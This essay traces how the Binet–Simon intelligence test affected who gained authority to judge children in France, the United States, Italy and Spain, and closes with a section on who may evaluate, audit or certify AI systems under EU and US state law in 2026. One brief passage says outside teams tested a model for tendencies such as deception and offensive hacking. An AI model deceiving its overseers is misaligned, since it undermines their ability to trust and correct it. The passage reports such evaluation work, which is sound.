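Historians have also argued about why the special classes appeared. Bélanger (2000), in *Les contradictions de l'histoire*, describes two camps. Muel-Dreyfus, and Pinell in an earlier book with Zafiropoulos, argued that special education met the bourgeoisie's wish to "normalise" or "moralise" social classes it considered deviant. Vial and her colleagues paid more attention to the individuals who got the classes created. Bélanger thinks the first camp raised questions that few people had asked before the 1960s, but that some events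 and some people's views do not fit its explanation.

Jeannot's speech contains evidence for both. He warned that children who gave up on school ended up on the street, where they became "beardless" criminals and young prostitutes. Baguer likewise told Strauss that backward children in the big towns were a nuisance in class and later a danger to the population. But Jeannot argued too that a state that had made schooling compulsory had an absolute duty to provide it in a form every child could use. It is hard to say which of these arguments moved the deputies.

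Vial's approach is more useful for the narrower question of who gained the power to decide, because the drafts show who added and defended particular clauses. Most of these people worked in or for the education ministry. Baguer, a schoolteacher, did especially well. Of the three men on the commission who could claim to know these children, he was the one who got the official job. The ministry sent him round the country to prepare the way for the classes, put him in charge of inspecting them, and had him train their future teachers.

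### Classes, clinics and asylums up to 1930

By March 1908 there were five special classes in Paris and its suburbs, according to Jeannot, and Bordeaux had opened some too. Lyon and other towns were preparing to follow. Klein writes that Binet and Simon opened the early classes in Paris, but Jeannot credited the first one to Ferrand, who directed it at the school in the rue Lecomte, and to Bédorez, who had authorised it. Binet and Simon themselves claimed only to have supervised the organisation of some classes.

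Jeannot thanked many people in his speech, including Bourneville and Dr Voisin of the Salpêtrière, but he did not mention Binet. He also told the teachers to stop relying exclusively on a "somewhat nebulous" psychology and to put physiology first. He meant the abstract psychology of the philosophers, which Binet also dismissed. But the training he announced for the autumn would pair a talk by a specialist doctor with a demonstration by a specialised teacher, with no part for psychologists. Jeannot was speaking in front of the ministry's director, so the speech is not a neutral source on who deserved the credit, but it does suggest that in 1908 a school inspector could describe the whole enterprise without thinking of Binet's scale.

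It is hard to establish how often the boards used the scale after 1909. They did not have to use it, and Article 12 did not require them to report how they had examined a child. Simon later trained student teachers and supervised their practical work in experimental education at the Sorbonne, so some teachers presumably learned to give the tests. But Huteau (2016) writes in *Alfred Binet et la psychologie de l'intelligence* that the scales spread mainly from the United States, which would be odd if every French board had been using one.

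The clearest evidence that the method caught on in France comes from psychiatrists, who adopted the psychologists' tests and kept their own patients. Roger Dupouy and Pierre Mâle, two doctors at a Paris centre for psychiatry, published a practical guide to placing abnormal children, *L'enfance anormale* (Dupouy and Mâle, 1930). They wrote that psychological tests gave relatively precise results, and they used mental age, the age at which a typical child does as well on the tests, to define the three terms that the alienists had applied so inconsistently in 1905. An idiot had a mental age below 3, an imbecile one of 3 to 7, and a *débile* one of 7 to 12.

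The guide also describes a different route into a special class. Dupouy and Mâle wrote that eleven clinics in and around Paris established a child's weakness through a "psycho-pedagogical" and a medical examination. The child might then attend a special class while still living at home. They named the person in charge at nine of the clinics, and all nine were doctors. They did not mention the board in this passage. They were writing as doctors and may have described only the part of the system they knew, but a family following their advice would have met a psychiatrist before a school inspector.

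Their lists make it possible to count what existed twenty-one years after the law:

| Provision listed in 1930 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary schools with special classes, Paris and suburbs | 15 |
| Other towns with special classes | 11 |
| Separate special day schools | 7 |
| Public asylums outside Paris with children's wards | 23 |

The first three rows add up to 33 places. Binet and Simon had wanted special classes of 10 to 20 pupils. If each of the 33 had five full classes of 20, which is a generous assumption, they would have had 3,300 pupils in total, or about 8 per cent of the 40,000 abnormal children Jeannot had spoken of in 1908. The share falls below 2 per cent if we instead apply Binet and Simon's estimate of 5 per cent of schoolchildren to the 3.6 million pupils Baguer counted in public primary schools in 1907. The lists may be incomplete, and Dupouy and Mâle gave no pupil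 numbers, but only very large omissions would raise these shares much.

Four of the seven special schools were in Strasbourg, Mulhouse, Colmar and Metz, which had belonged to Germany until 1918. Germany had built special schools long before France did, so France may have inherited these four rather than founded them under its own law. Outside the Paris region, 23 asylums had children's wards, while 17 towns had a special class or school.

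So the schools' gain over the asylums was real but small. The law let abnormal children receive a public education without a stay in hospital, and a few towns paid for it. Little had changed for children whom doctors considered beyond improvement. Dupouy and Mâle explained that a family in the Seine *département* could have such a child admitted to an asylum with a medical certificate, proof of identity and evidence of residence. No teacher or inspector took part in that decision. The classes grew slowly, probably more because the law was optional and money was lacking, as Baguer had warned, than because of any resistance from the alienists.

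### Psychologists reach the schools

School psychology in France began in 1945, forty years after Binet's scale. Bélanger writes that school psychologists seem to have had the task of recruiting pupils for the special classes from the beginning. At a 1948 meeting held under UNESCO, the organisers officially invited them to detect both backward and gifted children. Binet had had this work in mind for psychologists, but it was not the main aim of the service's founders. The Langevin–Wallon plan for reforming French education after the war had given school psychologists the wider job of helping all pupils adapt to school.

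René Zazzo, one of the founders, later explained that the job had narrowed because psychologists who wanted schools to accept them turned to the most urgent problem, children who had fallen behind, where the need for them was clearest. The ministry's department for maladjusted children also unofficially gave school psychology about twenty posts a year. Zazzo called this a poisoned gift. The posts gave psychologists a foothold but tied them to sorting children for special classes.

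Bélanger doubts the usual explanation that schools, overwhelmed by compulsory education, had called for psychologists to detect the children scientifically. Many teachers did not want psychologists. In 1947, Marguerite Bourdier became a psychologist at the Paris school where she had taught for years. She worried that her former colleagues would think she had deserted them or suspect her of checking their methods and results, and she felt she had to prove that she had come only to help. If schools had been waiting for psychologists since 1905, she should have had an easier welcome.

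Most of these first school psychologists, like Bourdier, were former teachers. Henri Wallon, after whom the reform plan is named, was a doctor who ran one of the clinics on Dupouy and Mâle's list in 1930. The new occupation therefore drew on the two professions that had shared the board since 1909. French law did not protect the title of psychologist until 1985, and psychologists in primary schools kept the status of teachers until 2017, when the government created a single corps of psychologists for the education service.

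## Did the test give psychologists authority in other countries?

In France the Binet–Simon scale gave psychologists a respected method but no seat on the board that chose the children. American psychologists gained more authority. Goddard brought the tests to the United States in 1908, and by about 1917 several states had given psychologists a legal say in who went into an institution. But they could not stop untrained people from giving the test, and psychiatrists took charge of many of the clinics where psychologists worked. In Rome and Barcelona, doctors used intelligence tests themselves.

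### Goddard's pamphlet

Goddard opened a research laboratory in September 1906 at a training school in Vineland, New Jersey, for "feeble-minded" children, an American term that often covered every grade of mental deficiency. In his introduction to the 1916 translation of Binet and Simon, he recalled searching bibliographies and asking friends for anything that might help him study these children. He missed the 1905 articles because American psychologists had paid them so little attention. He learned of the tests only in the spring of 1908, when he visited Ovide Decroly, a doctor in Brussels who had just tried them.

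Goddard disliked the revised scale of 1908, which grouped tasks by the age at which most children could do them. He found it "too easy, too simple" and put the article aside for some weeks. When he tried the scale on the Vineland children, the results agreed with what the staff already knew about them, and this won him over. This was a fairly weak check, because the staff's opinion of a child was the kind of impression that Binet distrusted.

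Mülberger's history of intelligence testing, *Biographies of a Scientific Subject* (2020), reports that Goddard first convinced physicians that the scale was efficient and then planned its use in schools. Binet had presented his method as a way to correct the doctors' bad diagnoses, whereas Goddard offered it to doctors as a useful tool, which probably helped it gain entry to the institutions they ran.

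In January 1910 Henry Goddard published a summary that cut Binet and Simon's 90 pages to 16. By 1916 his laboratory had distributed 22,000 copies of the pamphlet and 88,000 record blanks, by his account without advertising. Some readers never tested anybody, and others probably printed their own forms, so the ratio of four blanks to each pamphlet doesn't show how many children the average examiner had tested. But many examiners must have had very little practice, whereas Binet and Simon had examined more than three hundred children by the time they published the 1908 scale.

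Goddard later admitted that the short version had done Binet and Simon an injustice, because critics attacked the scale without understanding its purpose. The complete translation took him another six years.

### Who was fit to give it?

Clara Harrison Town ran the psychological laboratory at the Lincoln State School and Colony in Illinois. In *The Binet-Simon Scale and the Psychologist*, Town (1912) complained that American educators had received the tests without the commentary. They were used to complicated laboratory apparatus and were delighted with a test that required only a few pictures, some bits of wood and a little money. In her view, they had overlooked the main piece of equipment, a mind trained in psychology.

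She quoted at length from what Binet had written for such readers. In 1908 he had warned that the scale was not an automatic device, like a weighing machine that prints a ticket, and had told readers to give up the idea of a method precise enough "to be trusted to everyone." He compared the scale to a microscope, which is useless to someone who can't interpret what he sees. In 1911 he added that anyone could use the scale out of curiosity or for a rough estimate, but that the result had scientific value only if the examiner had trained in a laboratory of pedagogy or knew psychological experiments well.

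This position is reasonable, but it was very hard to enforce. A teacher with the pamphlet and a psychologist with ten years' experience would both write down a mental age, and a school principal or judge reading it could not tell which of them had measured it.

Town did show that people misunderstood the tests. Leonard Ayres, who had published a critique of the scale, wrote that one test asked children about the words "pleasure" and "honor", but Binet's pair was "pleasure" and "happiness", which are much harder to tell apart. Another test asked the child to draw the shape that two pieces of a cut card would make if one piece were turned round. Ayres thought the child had to describe the shape in words, and reported finding nobody who could. If a published critic made these mistakes, teachers working from a summary presumably made them too.

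In October 1913 J. E. Wallace Wallin, a psychologist who had worked at a New Jersey institution for epileptics, began a survey to find out who was giving the tests. *Before Boulder* (Farreras, 2001), a history of American clinical psychology, describes the survey. Wallin wrote to the school superintendents of every American city with more than 4,000 people, and 302 of them, about 22 per cent, replied. He found that in 74 per cent of cases the examiners were what he called "Binet testers", meaning teachers, principals and other people without the training he thought necessary. Many had spent two years at a teachers' college, and some had also taken a six-week summer course on the scale.

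Wallin wanted three or four years of technical training and clinical experience, a standard few people in the country could have met in 1913. The low response rate also makes the exact percentage doubtful. But his survey suggests that psychologists had lost control of school testing within five years of Goddard's trip to Brussels, if they had ever had it.

Wallin blamed some of his colleagues. He accused Goddard and others of claiming that anybody who could read the directions could give the tests, and said they stood to profit from selling them. Wallin and Goddard may not have been on good terms. Farreras passes on a story that Goddard invited Wallin to stand in for him at Vineland in 1910, then realised when Wallin arrived that he had mistaken him for someone else.

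Other psychologists did not mind if assistants gave the tests. R. H. Sylvester argued in *Clinical Psychology Adversely Criticized* (1913) that this saved the examiner time and helped him understand the case. He also noticed that parents and others expected a mental diagnosis to be as exact as an acid test, and a trained psychologist's careful reservations were unlikely to satisfy them.

In 1915 the American Psychological Association (APA) passed a shortened version of a resolution that Wallin had drafted. The resolution discouraged people who were "psychologically unqualified" from using mental tests for diagnosis, but the association had no means of enforcing it.

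### The psychiatrists object

While psychologists were complaining about amateurs, state legislatures were giving psychologists new powers. Farreras lists the laws:

| State | Date | What the law provided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | 1915 | A psychologist could be one of the two experts who certified a person for commitment to an institution |
| California | 1917 | Decisions on whether dependent or delinquent children were feeble-minded could rest on standardized tests given by psychologists |
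| Kansas and Oregon | Around the same time | Two physicians could decide, or one physician and one psychologist |
| Missouri | After 1916 | A child had to take an individual intelligence test before assignment to a school for "mental defectives" |

The first Illinois commission consisted of a psychiatrist, William Healy, and a psychologist, Augusta Bronner, so even in Illinois the psychologist shared the decision with a doctor. That was still more authority than French psychologists had gained, and the decision concerned a person's liberty rather than a place in a special class.

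In December 1916 the New York Psychiatrical Society appointed a committee on the activities of clinical psychologists, and in 1917 it published the committee's report in the leading medical and psychological journals. The society praised mental tests but objected to how people used them. It said that most of the testing in schools, courts and prisons was done without any medically trained person, and that the examiners who took it upon themselves to diagnose people and decide where to send them were most often those with the least scientific training. The society disapproved of psychologists judging anyone's mental condition when the finding would affect the person's "future care and career". It also wanted qualified physicians to carry out or directly supervise any responsible clinical use of psychology.

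The society's best argument concerned commitment. It wrote that locking a person up permanently against his will was among the most serious responsibilities a physician could have, and that the examiner had to be able to consider all the medical factors. Binet and Simon would have agreed with part of this, since they relied on doctors to find the children who were ill rather than deficient. But the argument supports requiring a medical examination as well as a psychological one, not having the doctor supervise the psychologist. The society also said it knew of many instances in which patients or the community had suffered, but the passages Farreras quotes do not describe any.

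William Burgess Cornell, medical director of the New York City Children's Hospital and School, was ruder in a 1917 article, calling clinical psychologists a "new hybrid genus" who treated the Binet scale as a fetish and loved to be mistaken for doctors of medicine. He would let them invent tests, train testers and record results, but not diagnose. He mostly blamed his own profession for letting them in. He wrote that Binet had been a physician and that physicians did most of this work in France and England, whereas American doctors had been very slow to take it up. He was wrong about Binet, whose doctorate was in science.

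Cornell was willing to let psychologists give the test but wanted psychiatrists to interpret it. As Farreras points out, Wallin had made the same argument against the Binet testers, who he thought could give the test but should leave its interpretation to psychologists.

Shepherd Ivory Franz replied to the society in the *Psychological Bulletin*, which he edited. He was a psychologist at St Elizabeths, a federal mental hospital in Washington, and held an honorary medical degree, so he knew both professions well. He denied that only a psychiatrist could determine a patient's mental state, and doubted that many psychiatrists were competent to handle a person's "whole mental and physical life", as the society had put it. There were also too few psychiatrists to do all the testing and give all the testimony. He suggested that if some states had turned to psychologists, it was conceivably because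 earlier medical testimony "was not satisfactory".

Franz's last point resembles Binet's complaint about the Paris certificates, but Franz offered it only as a possibility. An obvious test would have been for psychologists and psychiatrists to examine the same people separately and see how often each group's members agreed with one another. Farreras reports no such test by either side.

In April 1921, the National Research Council, a scientific body set up during the First World War, brought together eleven associations from psychology and psychiatry. The psychologist Robert Woodworth told the meeting that psychologists had caused offence by "aping the medical profession", and psychiatrists by claiming on paper a large territory that nobody occupied. He advised psychologists to stay independent and give up medical words such as "diagnosis" and "clinic". The two sides agreed on little except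 the hope that psychologists would stop calling themselves "clinical".

### Twenty-five certificates

Psychologists tried to answer the criticism by raising their own standards. Seven of them, including Wallin, founded the American Association of Clinical Psychologists in Pittsburgh on 28 December 1917. *Clinical Psychologists Organize*, a notice from the time, reported that the association had 45 charter members, all with doctorates, and that one of its aims was to help establish "definite standards of professional fitness". Many members of the APA saw the new body as a rival. It dissolved two years later and became the APA's Clinical Section.

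The APA had meanwhile appointed its own committee on the qualifications of examiners, in response to the New York psychiatrists. After several more committees, it adopted a plan in December 1921 to certify "consulting psychologists". Applicants needed a doctorate or an equivalent qualification, had to be members of the association, and had to pay 35 dollars. Thirteen people received certificates in 1922, nine in 1923, and one in each of the next three years. The Clinical Section alone had 56 members, so most of the people best placed to apply did not.

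The committee had also proposed a lower licence for college graduates who would give tests under a certified psychologist but not interpret them. This was the only part of the scheme that could have covered the Binet testers, and the APA rejected it. Its members did not want a scientific society to vouch for the training of people who had no interest in science.

In 1926 the certification committee complained that the council of the American Psychological Association (APA) had not acted on a report that one certificate holder was having sexual relations with a client. The committee asked the APA either to disclaim responsibility for its members' conduct or to set up a procedure for handling charges. The following year the APA voted 73 to 20 to stop certifying and recommended refunding the fees. Margaret Washburn, who chaired the review, explained that anyone who could meet the standard was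 already "so well established" that they did not need a certificate.

She was right, but mainly because nobody else needed the certificate either. A school board could hire anyone it liked, and no state restricted the title of psychologist. Medical licences worked because the law punished people who practised without one.

Psychiatrists, by contrast, gained control of a new kind of workplace, the child guidance clinic. The National Committee for Mental Hygiene, which physicians dominated, opened its first in 1921. Ten years later there were 25 full-time clinics and more than 200 part-time ones, and the committee approved a clinic only if a psychiatrist directed it. The psychologist gave the tests and a social worker took the family history, but the psychiatrist decided on the treatment. This arrangement gave psychologists plenty of work, in roughly the role Cornell had wanted for them.

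### What a low score could lead to

Binet's rule for schools was that the test could clear a child whom teachers suspected but could not by itself condemn one. American examiners often condemned people on the test alone. Cornell described lay workers who went into schools, reformatories and jails and diagnosed feeble-mindedness on almost no basis except the scale. He was hostile to these workers, but the California law did let such a decision rest on tests. Mülberger writes that schools put some low scorers into separate tracks, and that others went into institutions like the one at Vineland.

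American psychologists also changed what a low score meant. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern had proposed dividing a child's mental age by his actual age, which gives the intelligence quotient, or IQ. Lewis Terman of Stanford University published the most successful American version of the scale in 1916, and he promoted the idea that a person's IQ stayed constant whatever his schooling or surroundings. In 1922 he wrote that mental abilities were "chiefly a matter of original endowment". Binet had wanted special classes for children with low scores because he thought training could improve their intelligence. If Terman was right, a child who had a low IQ at seven would have a low IQ for life.

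During the war, psychologists gave written group tests to about 1,750,000 army recruits. Their 1921 report put the average mental age of white men at 13, close to the level at which examiners diagnosed deficiency. The journalist Walter Lippmann objected that the age standards had to be wrong. He was very probably right, since an average adult can hardly be close to deficient compared with other adults. But many readers took the figure as proof that the nation's intelligence was in danger.

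The worst use of the label was sterilization. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld the forced sterilization of people the authorities called feeble-minded, and Mülberger puts the resulting number of coerced operations at around 70,000. It is difficult to say how much of this the test caused. Indiana passed the first sterilization law in 1907, a year before Goddard heard of the scale, so eugenic policy did not depend on it. Psychologists also shared responsibility with physicians, including Albert Priddy and John Bell, the successive superintendents of the Virginia institution that held Carrie Buck. The scale probably made the diagnosis harder for a patient to dispute by making it look like a measurement.

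Mülberger reports that Snyderman and Herrnstein reviewed the record in 1983 and found that Congress had taken virtually no notice of the army tests when it passed the Immigration Act of 1924, which restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Several writers have claimed that the test results helped to pass the act, but this is wrong, or at least badly exaggerated.

The New York psychiatrists were therefore right to worry about people losing their liberty after a short test by a poorly trained examiner. But their remedy would not have protected Carrie Buck, because doctors were already in charge of her case.

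### Doctors with tests in Rome and Barcelona

Sante De Sanctis (1862–1935) was a psychiatrist who also taught psychology at the University of Rome. In 1899 he founded a training school for disadvantaged and feeble-minded children. He presented his own intelligence test in April 1905, at the same Rome congress where attendees heard about the Binet–Simon scale. Binet had wanted him to read the French paper, but De Sanctis was busy helping to run the congress, so a colleague of Binet's read it.

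*Making Up Intelligence Scales*, by Cicciola, Foschi and Lombardo, compares De Sanctis's test with Binet's. De Sanctis used six tasks. In the first two, the child handed over one of five coloured balls and then pointed out which ball it had been. In the third and fourth, he picked out the cubes from a mixture of wooden blocks and marked the matching shapes on a card. In the fifth, he counted twelve cubes and said which was the largest and which the farthest away. In the sixth, he said whether larger objects were always heavier, and whether distant objects were really smaller or only looked it. De Sanctis rated the child's deficiency as high if he could not get past the second task, medium if he stopped at the fourth, and light if he managed the fifth but not all of the sixth.

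De Sanctis's test was shorter than Binet's and looked at least as easy to give, but he insisted that the child had to be calm, healthy and in a good mood, and that only "a capable expert or an experienced doctor" would know how to choose the moment. He first observed the child clinically, to separate real deficiency from the effects of poverty or bad schooling, and then used the test to grade the deficiency. In 1925 he was still reminding readers that the test gave good results when very skilled people used it. He also refused to calculate a mental age, because he did not believe that children in every social setting developed on the same timetable.

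De Sanctis thus tied the test to the clinical examination more firmly than Binet had, and a teacher could do little with the test alone. The drawback was that he never standardized it on a large population. Mülberger calls it very popular among European physicians, but Cicciola and colleagues, who have studied the Italian sources more closely, say its use remained limited even in Italy.

Italian psychologists had also worked in schools. Zaccaria Treves and Umberto Saffiotti tested 962 children and sorted them into weak, medium and strong. Saffiotti warned early on that Binet's scale could lead schools to discriminate against feeble-minded children. Then the psychologists lost their institutional support. Philosophers such as Benedetto Croce and Giovanni Gentile refused to accept that psychology was a science independent of philosophy and medicine. A decree of 1916 removed experimental psychology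 from the schools that trained teachers, and De Sanctis remarked bitterly that the philosophers had at last disinfected those schools of psychology's smell. Gentile, as Mussolini's education minister, reduced psychology's place further in 1923.

By the 1920s, testing in Italy had largely stopped outside medical clinics. Cicciola and colleagues think the philosophers' hostility was probably the reason, and the timing fits. Doctors kept using the tests because they had their own patients and wards, which the philosophers could not take away.

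Physicians in Barcelona took up Binet and Simon's scale soon after its publication (Mülberger, Gómez-González and colleagues, 2019, *Testing the Intelligence of Barcelona's Schoolchildren in 1908*). The city government had hired them to find pupils who were physically, mentally or socially "feeble", and they measured and tested 420 boys and girls. Those selected could go to subsidized summer camps in the country, so parents were eager to have their children chosen. The camps must have tempted some parents into the coaching that Binet and Simon had feared.

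Children with low scores at the Barcelona camps got a holiday, because that was what the city had decided to pay for. The camps do not fit the account of Cicciola and colleagues, who mention Spain alongside America as a country where testers pursued eugenic selection.

In Spain, doctors faced competition from teachers. *Aims of teachers' psychometry* (Mülberger, Balltondre and Graus, 2014) describes how teachers tried to take over psychological measurement after the First World War, hoping to raise the standing of their own profession. They could use the test to further their ambitions, as Goddard had.

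### Why the same test had such different results

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described such disputes as competition between professions for jurisdiction over kinds of work. Professions press their claims in the workplace, before the public and in law. He argued that a profession does best when no one else does the work or its present holders do it badly. It then has to defend the work with abstract knowledge, which lets its members diagnose a problem, reason about it and choose a treatment. If neither profession wins outright, one may work under the other, or the two may divide the work.

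In the United States, Cornell admitted that doctors had neglected the field, and psychologists began working in it. They then won legal recognition in a few states but became subordinates in the child guidance clinics. In France, inspectors, teachers and doctors already held posts that let them judge the children, and Parliament put them on the board.

Abbott's theory also explains why the scale was an awkward basis for a profession. If the reasoning in a job becomes routine, lower-paid people can do it. Binet and Simon had turned much of the reasoning behind a diagnosis into a list of tasks and a scoring rule. This made the method easy to explain and spread, but psychologists struggled to say why a teacher with the pamphlet should not use it. They answered that interpretation took years of training. They may well have been right, but Wallin's survey counted people's qualifications and not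 their mistakes, and Farreras describes no trial in which trained examiners judged the same children more accurately than Binet testers did. Without such evidence, a superintendent with a small budget had little reason to pay for an examiner with a doctorate.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to fixed rules and calculations when outsiders distrust their judgement. He compared French state engineers, an elite corps whose judgement was respected, with US Army engineers, who came to rely on formal cost–benefit analysis because they had to defend their projects against rival agencies and Congress.

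Porter's account probably fits the scale too. A French inspector sat on an official board and could decide without giving a score. American school officials answered to local voters and could defend a mental age more easily than a principal's opinion. According to Mülberger's summary, John Carson similarly argues in *The Measure of Merit* (2007) that the French already had a selective school system to justify their elite, while Americans used intelligence to ration scarce places in terms that seemed objective. Porter's account fits Vineland less well, because nobody seems to have been attacking Goddard, who adopted the scale there because it sorted the children conveniently.

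Porter's account explains the demand for tests better than it explains the success of the testers. Officials who want a number to protect them from criticism may not care who produces it, and may even prefer an examiner who adds no judgement. So the pressure that spread the scale through American schools did little to help psychologists as a profession.

Besides the test itself, psychologists' authority probably depended most on who controlled access to the people being tested. Barcelona's city government hired doctors, so doctors gave the test. The mental hygiene committee would not approve a clinic under a psychologist, so psychologists worked for psychiatrists. The wording of the law was the next most important condition. Illinois psychologists gained a say in commitments because a statute named them, whereas the APA's certificate, which no statute mentioned, attracted 25 people. Psychologists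 also benefited when the established profession had left the work undone, as American doctors had. How well each profession judged the children seems to have mattered much less, partly because hardly anybody had measured it.

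## Who may certify an AI system at the end of 2026?

In December 2026, a company in the United States or the European Union can generally release a general-purpose AI model, such as the models behind chatbots, without outside approval. Governments require approval for a few uses of AI, chiefly in medical devices, which needed approval long before they contained AI. Outside evaluators have gained considerable access to the leading developers but have no power to stop them. Several stronger rules start in 2027 and 2028.

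American psychologists found in the 1920s that hardly anyone wanted a certificate that no statute mentioned. The power each of these bodies has over a developer therefore depends heavily on whether there is a law and how it is worded.

### Four acts that people call certification

An *evaluation* is a test or study of what an AI system can do or tends to do. An evaluator might give a model a hundred programming tasks and report that it finished sixty. An *audit* is a check by an outsider of whether a developer met stated requirements, such as running the safety tests it had promised. *Certification* is a formal statement by a recognised body that a system or organisation meets a stated requirement, usually a published standard. A *licence* is permission from a public authority to sell something or use it for a particular purpose, and the authority can refuse it.

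A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. If it promised only to test its model for dangerous abilities and publish the results, it would pass an audit by doing so, even if the results were alarming. In France after 1909, the Binet–Simon scale was a kind of evaluation, while the board's decision to admit a child to a special class was closer to a licence.

European law adds the term "conformity assessment", which is easy to misread. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) follows a 2008 EU regulation in defining it as demonstrating whether a product, process or organisation has fulfilled specified requirements. A company can do this by checking its own product, so the term does not imply that an outsider has checked it.

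### What a model can do and whether it is safe

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can break into badly protected bank computers. A bank's own security team might use the model safely, but releasing it to everybody could be reckless. Besides what the model can do, the safety of a release depends on who gets access, how well the safeguards work, how much damage a failure would do, and how much risk people are willing to accept, which is not a technical question.

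A model with no alarming abilities can also be unsafe. If a hospital relies on a model that misreads one X-ray in twenty, patients will suffer, even though nobody could use the model to attack a bank.

Most outside testing of general-purpose models concerns the first kind of question. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes asking outside teams to apply their own methods and reach a claim about a particular capability. For GPT-5, these teams tested offensive hacking, planning laboratory experiments, and how long the model could work unaided, as well as tendencies such as deception. OpenAI treated their work as a supplement to tests under its own safety policy, and it decided for itself whether to release the model.

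The nonprofit evaluator METR has come closer to judging safety. METR (2026) reviewed a section of a risk report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued about the catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. Reviewers of such an argument must decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion about risk, which a test score cannot show. But the review covered only one kind of risk, from models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and METR was not deciding whether Anthropic could sell anything.

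### The European Union relies mostly on self-assessment

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires a conformity assessment only for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk either because its use is on a list of sensitive uses, such as education, employment and critical infrastructure, or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under certain other EU laws.

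*Article 43*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, sets out who assesses the listed uses. A *notified body* is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has approved to assess products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- |
| Every listed use except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
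| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law |

Biometrics here means using faces or other bodily traits to identify people, sort them into categories, or infer their emotions. A provider that needs a notified body can choose any of them. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

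The education entry covers software that assigns pupils to schools or decides what level of education they should receive. A company selling an AI version of the examination that Binet and the asylum doctors argued about would therefore certify its own product.

*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, lists the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation to see whether the AI system complies, and verifies that it designed and developed the system as the documents describe. Authorities can ask for the documents later, but no outsider has to read them before the system goes on sale. If the provider substantially modifies the system, it has to repeat the assessment.

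A provider can also decide that a system on the list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must write down its reasons before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see them.

The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other listed uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The requirement to consider capacity suggests that a shortage of qualified assessors was one reason for relying on providers, though probably not the only one.

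Jacobs and colleagues criticise the arrangement for regulated products. Whether the AI in a product counts as high-risk depends on whether the product already needed an outside assessment, and lawmakers usually decided that with older dangers in mind. So a previously harmless product can escape scrutiny even if its new AI component is unreliable. Jacobs and colleagues work for the German Accreditation Body, which approves and monitors assessors, so they have a professional interest in outside assessment, though they say the views are their own. But readers can check their criticism against the text of the Act, and it seems right.

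### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act just before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The rules for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. The official reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. As a result, at the end of 2026 the Act does not yet require providers to assess their high-risk systems or have anyone else assess them.

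The amendments also temporarily allow notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices to check those products against the AI requirements before gaining separate approval for AI. Their independence and competence must already have been verified, and they must apply for the separate approval by 28 January 2028, six months before the AI rules for their products begin. The temporary power will therefore mainly help manufacturers who want to start early.

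When they apply, notified bodies will have to use a new list of codes to state which kinds of AI they can assess. Some codes cover types of product and others cover types of technology, with separate entries for text, images, audio, generative AI and "emerging" systems, which include AI agents. A body might gain approval for medical devices that analyse images but not for ones that generate text. Article 31 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and to have staff with experience of the relevant AI systems, data and computing, but it does not reserve the work for engineers or any other profession.

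Manufacturers gained too, since a high-risk AI component doesn't by itself oblige them to bring in a notified body. If the product's own law lets them avoid an outside assessment by following official standards, they can still do so, as long as they also follow standards covering all the AI requirements. The European Union moved machinery into a group that includes vehicles, where the AI Act's own assessment procedures do not apply. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the machinery rules.

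One amendment now makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for outside assessments of certain systems before they go on sale, including systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must give this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The assessments will probably cover little besides biometric systems, because AI in regulated products mostly stays with other authorities, and biometric systems are the only listed use that can need an outside assessment.

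### General-purpose models in Europe

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and none of them involves a notified body or a certificate. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must then reduce any risks it finds, and must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

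A provider can follow a code of practice to show how it meets these duties. The 2026 amendments include a reminder that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that the provider complies with the law. The Commission has sole authority over these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal, but it does not approve models in advance.

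The amendments gave the AI Office detailed powers over *systems* that companies build on their own models, such as a developer's chatbot. Its officials can enter premises, examine records, order a company to explain how its system works and appoint independent experts to help. A company that refuses to cooperate could be fined up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. These powers are much stronger than any private evaluator's, but it is less clear whether the office will have enough staff to use them. The European Union wrote that the office should have sufficient permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but made this subject to the usual budget negotiations and did not specify what qualifications the staff need.

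### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of "frontier" models, which the New York and Illinois laws define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The laws concern catastrophic risks, roughly those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Slightly wrong tax advice given to thousands of people would not count as a catastrophic risk.

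California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new model. New York copied these duties closely, and *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two states' required frameworks and reports identical. Both states require developers to describe how they use outside parties to assess risks. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls this a "self-described policy commitment" and not a duty to have an audit. Because neither state requires an audit, neither sets qualifications for auditors.

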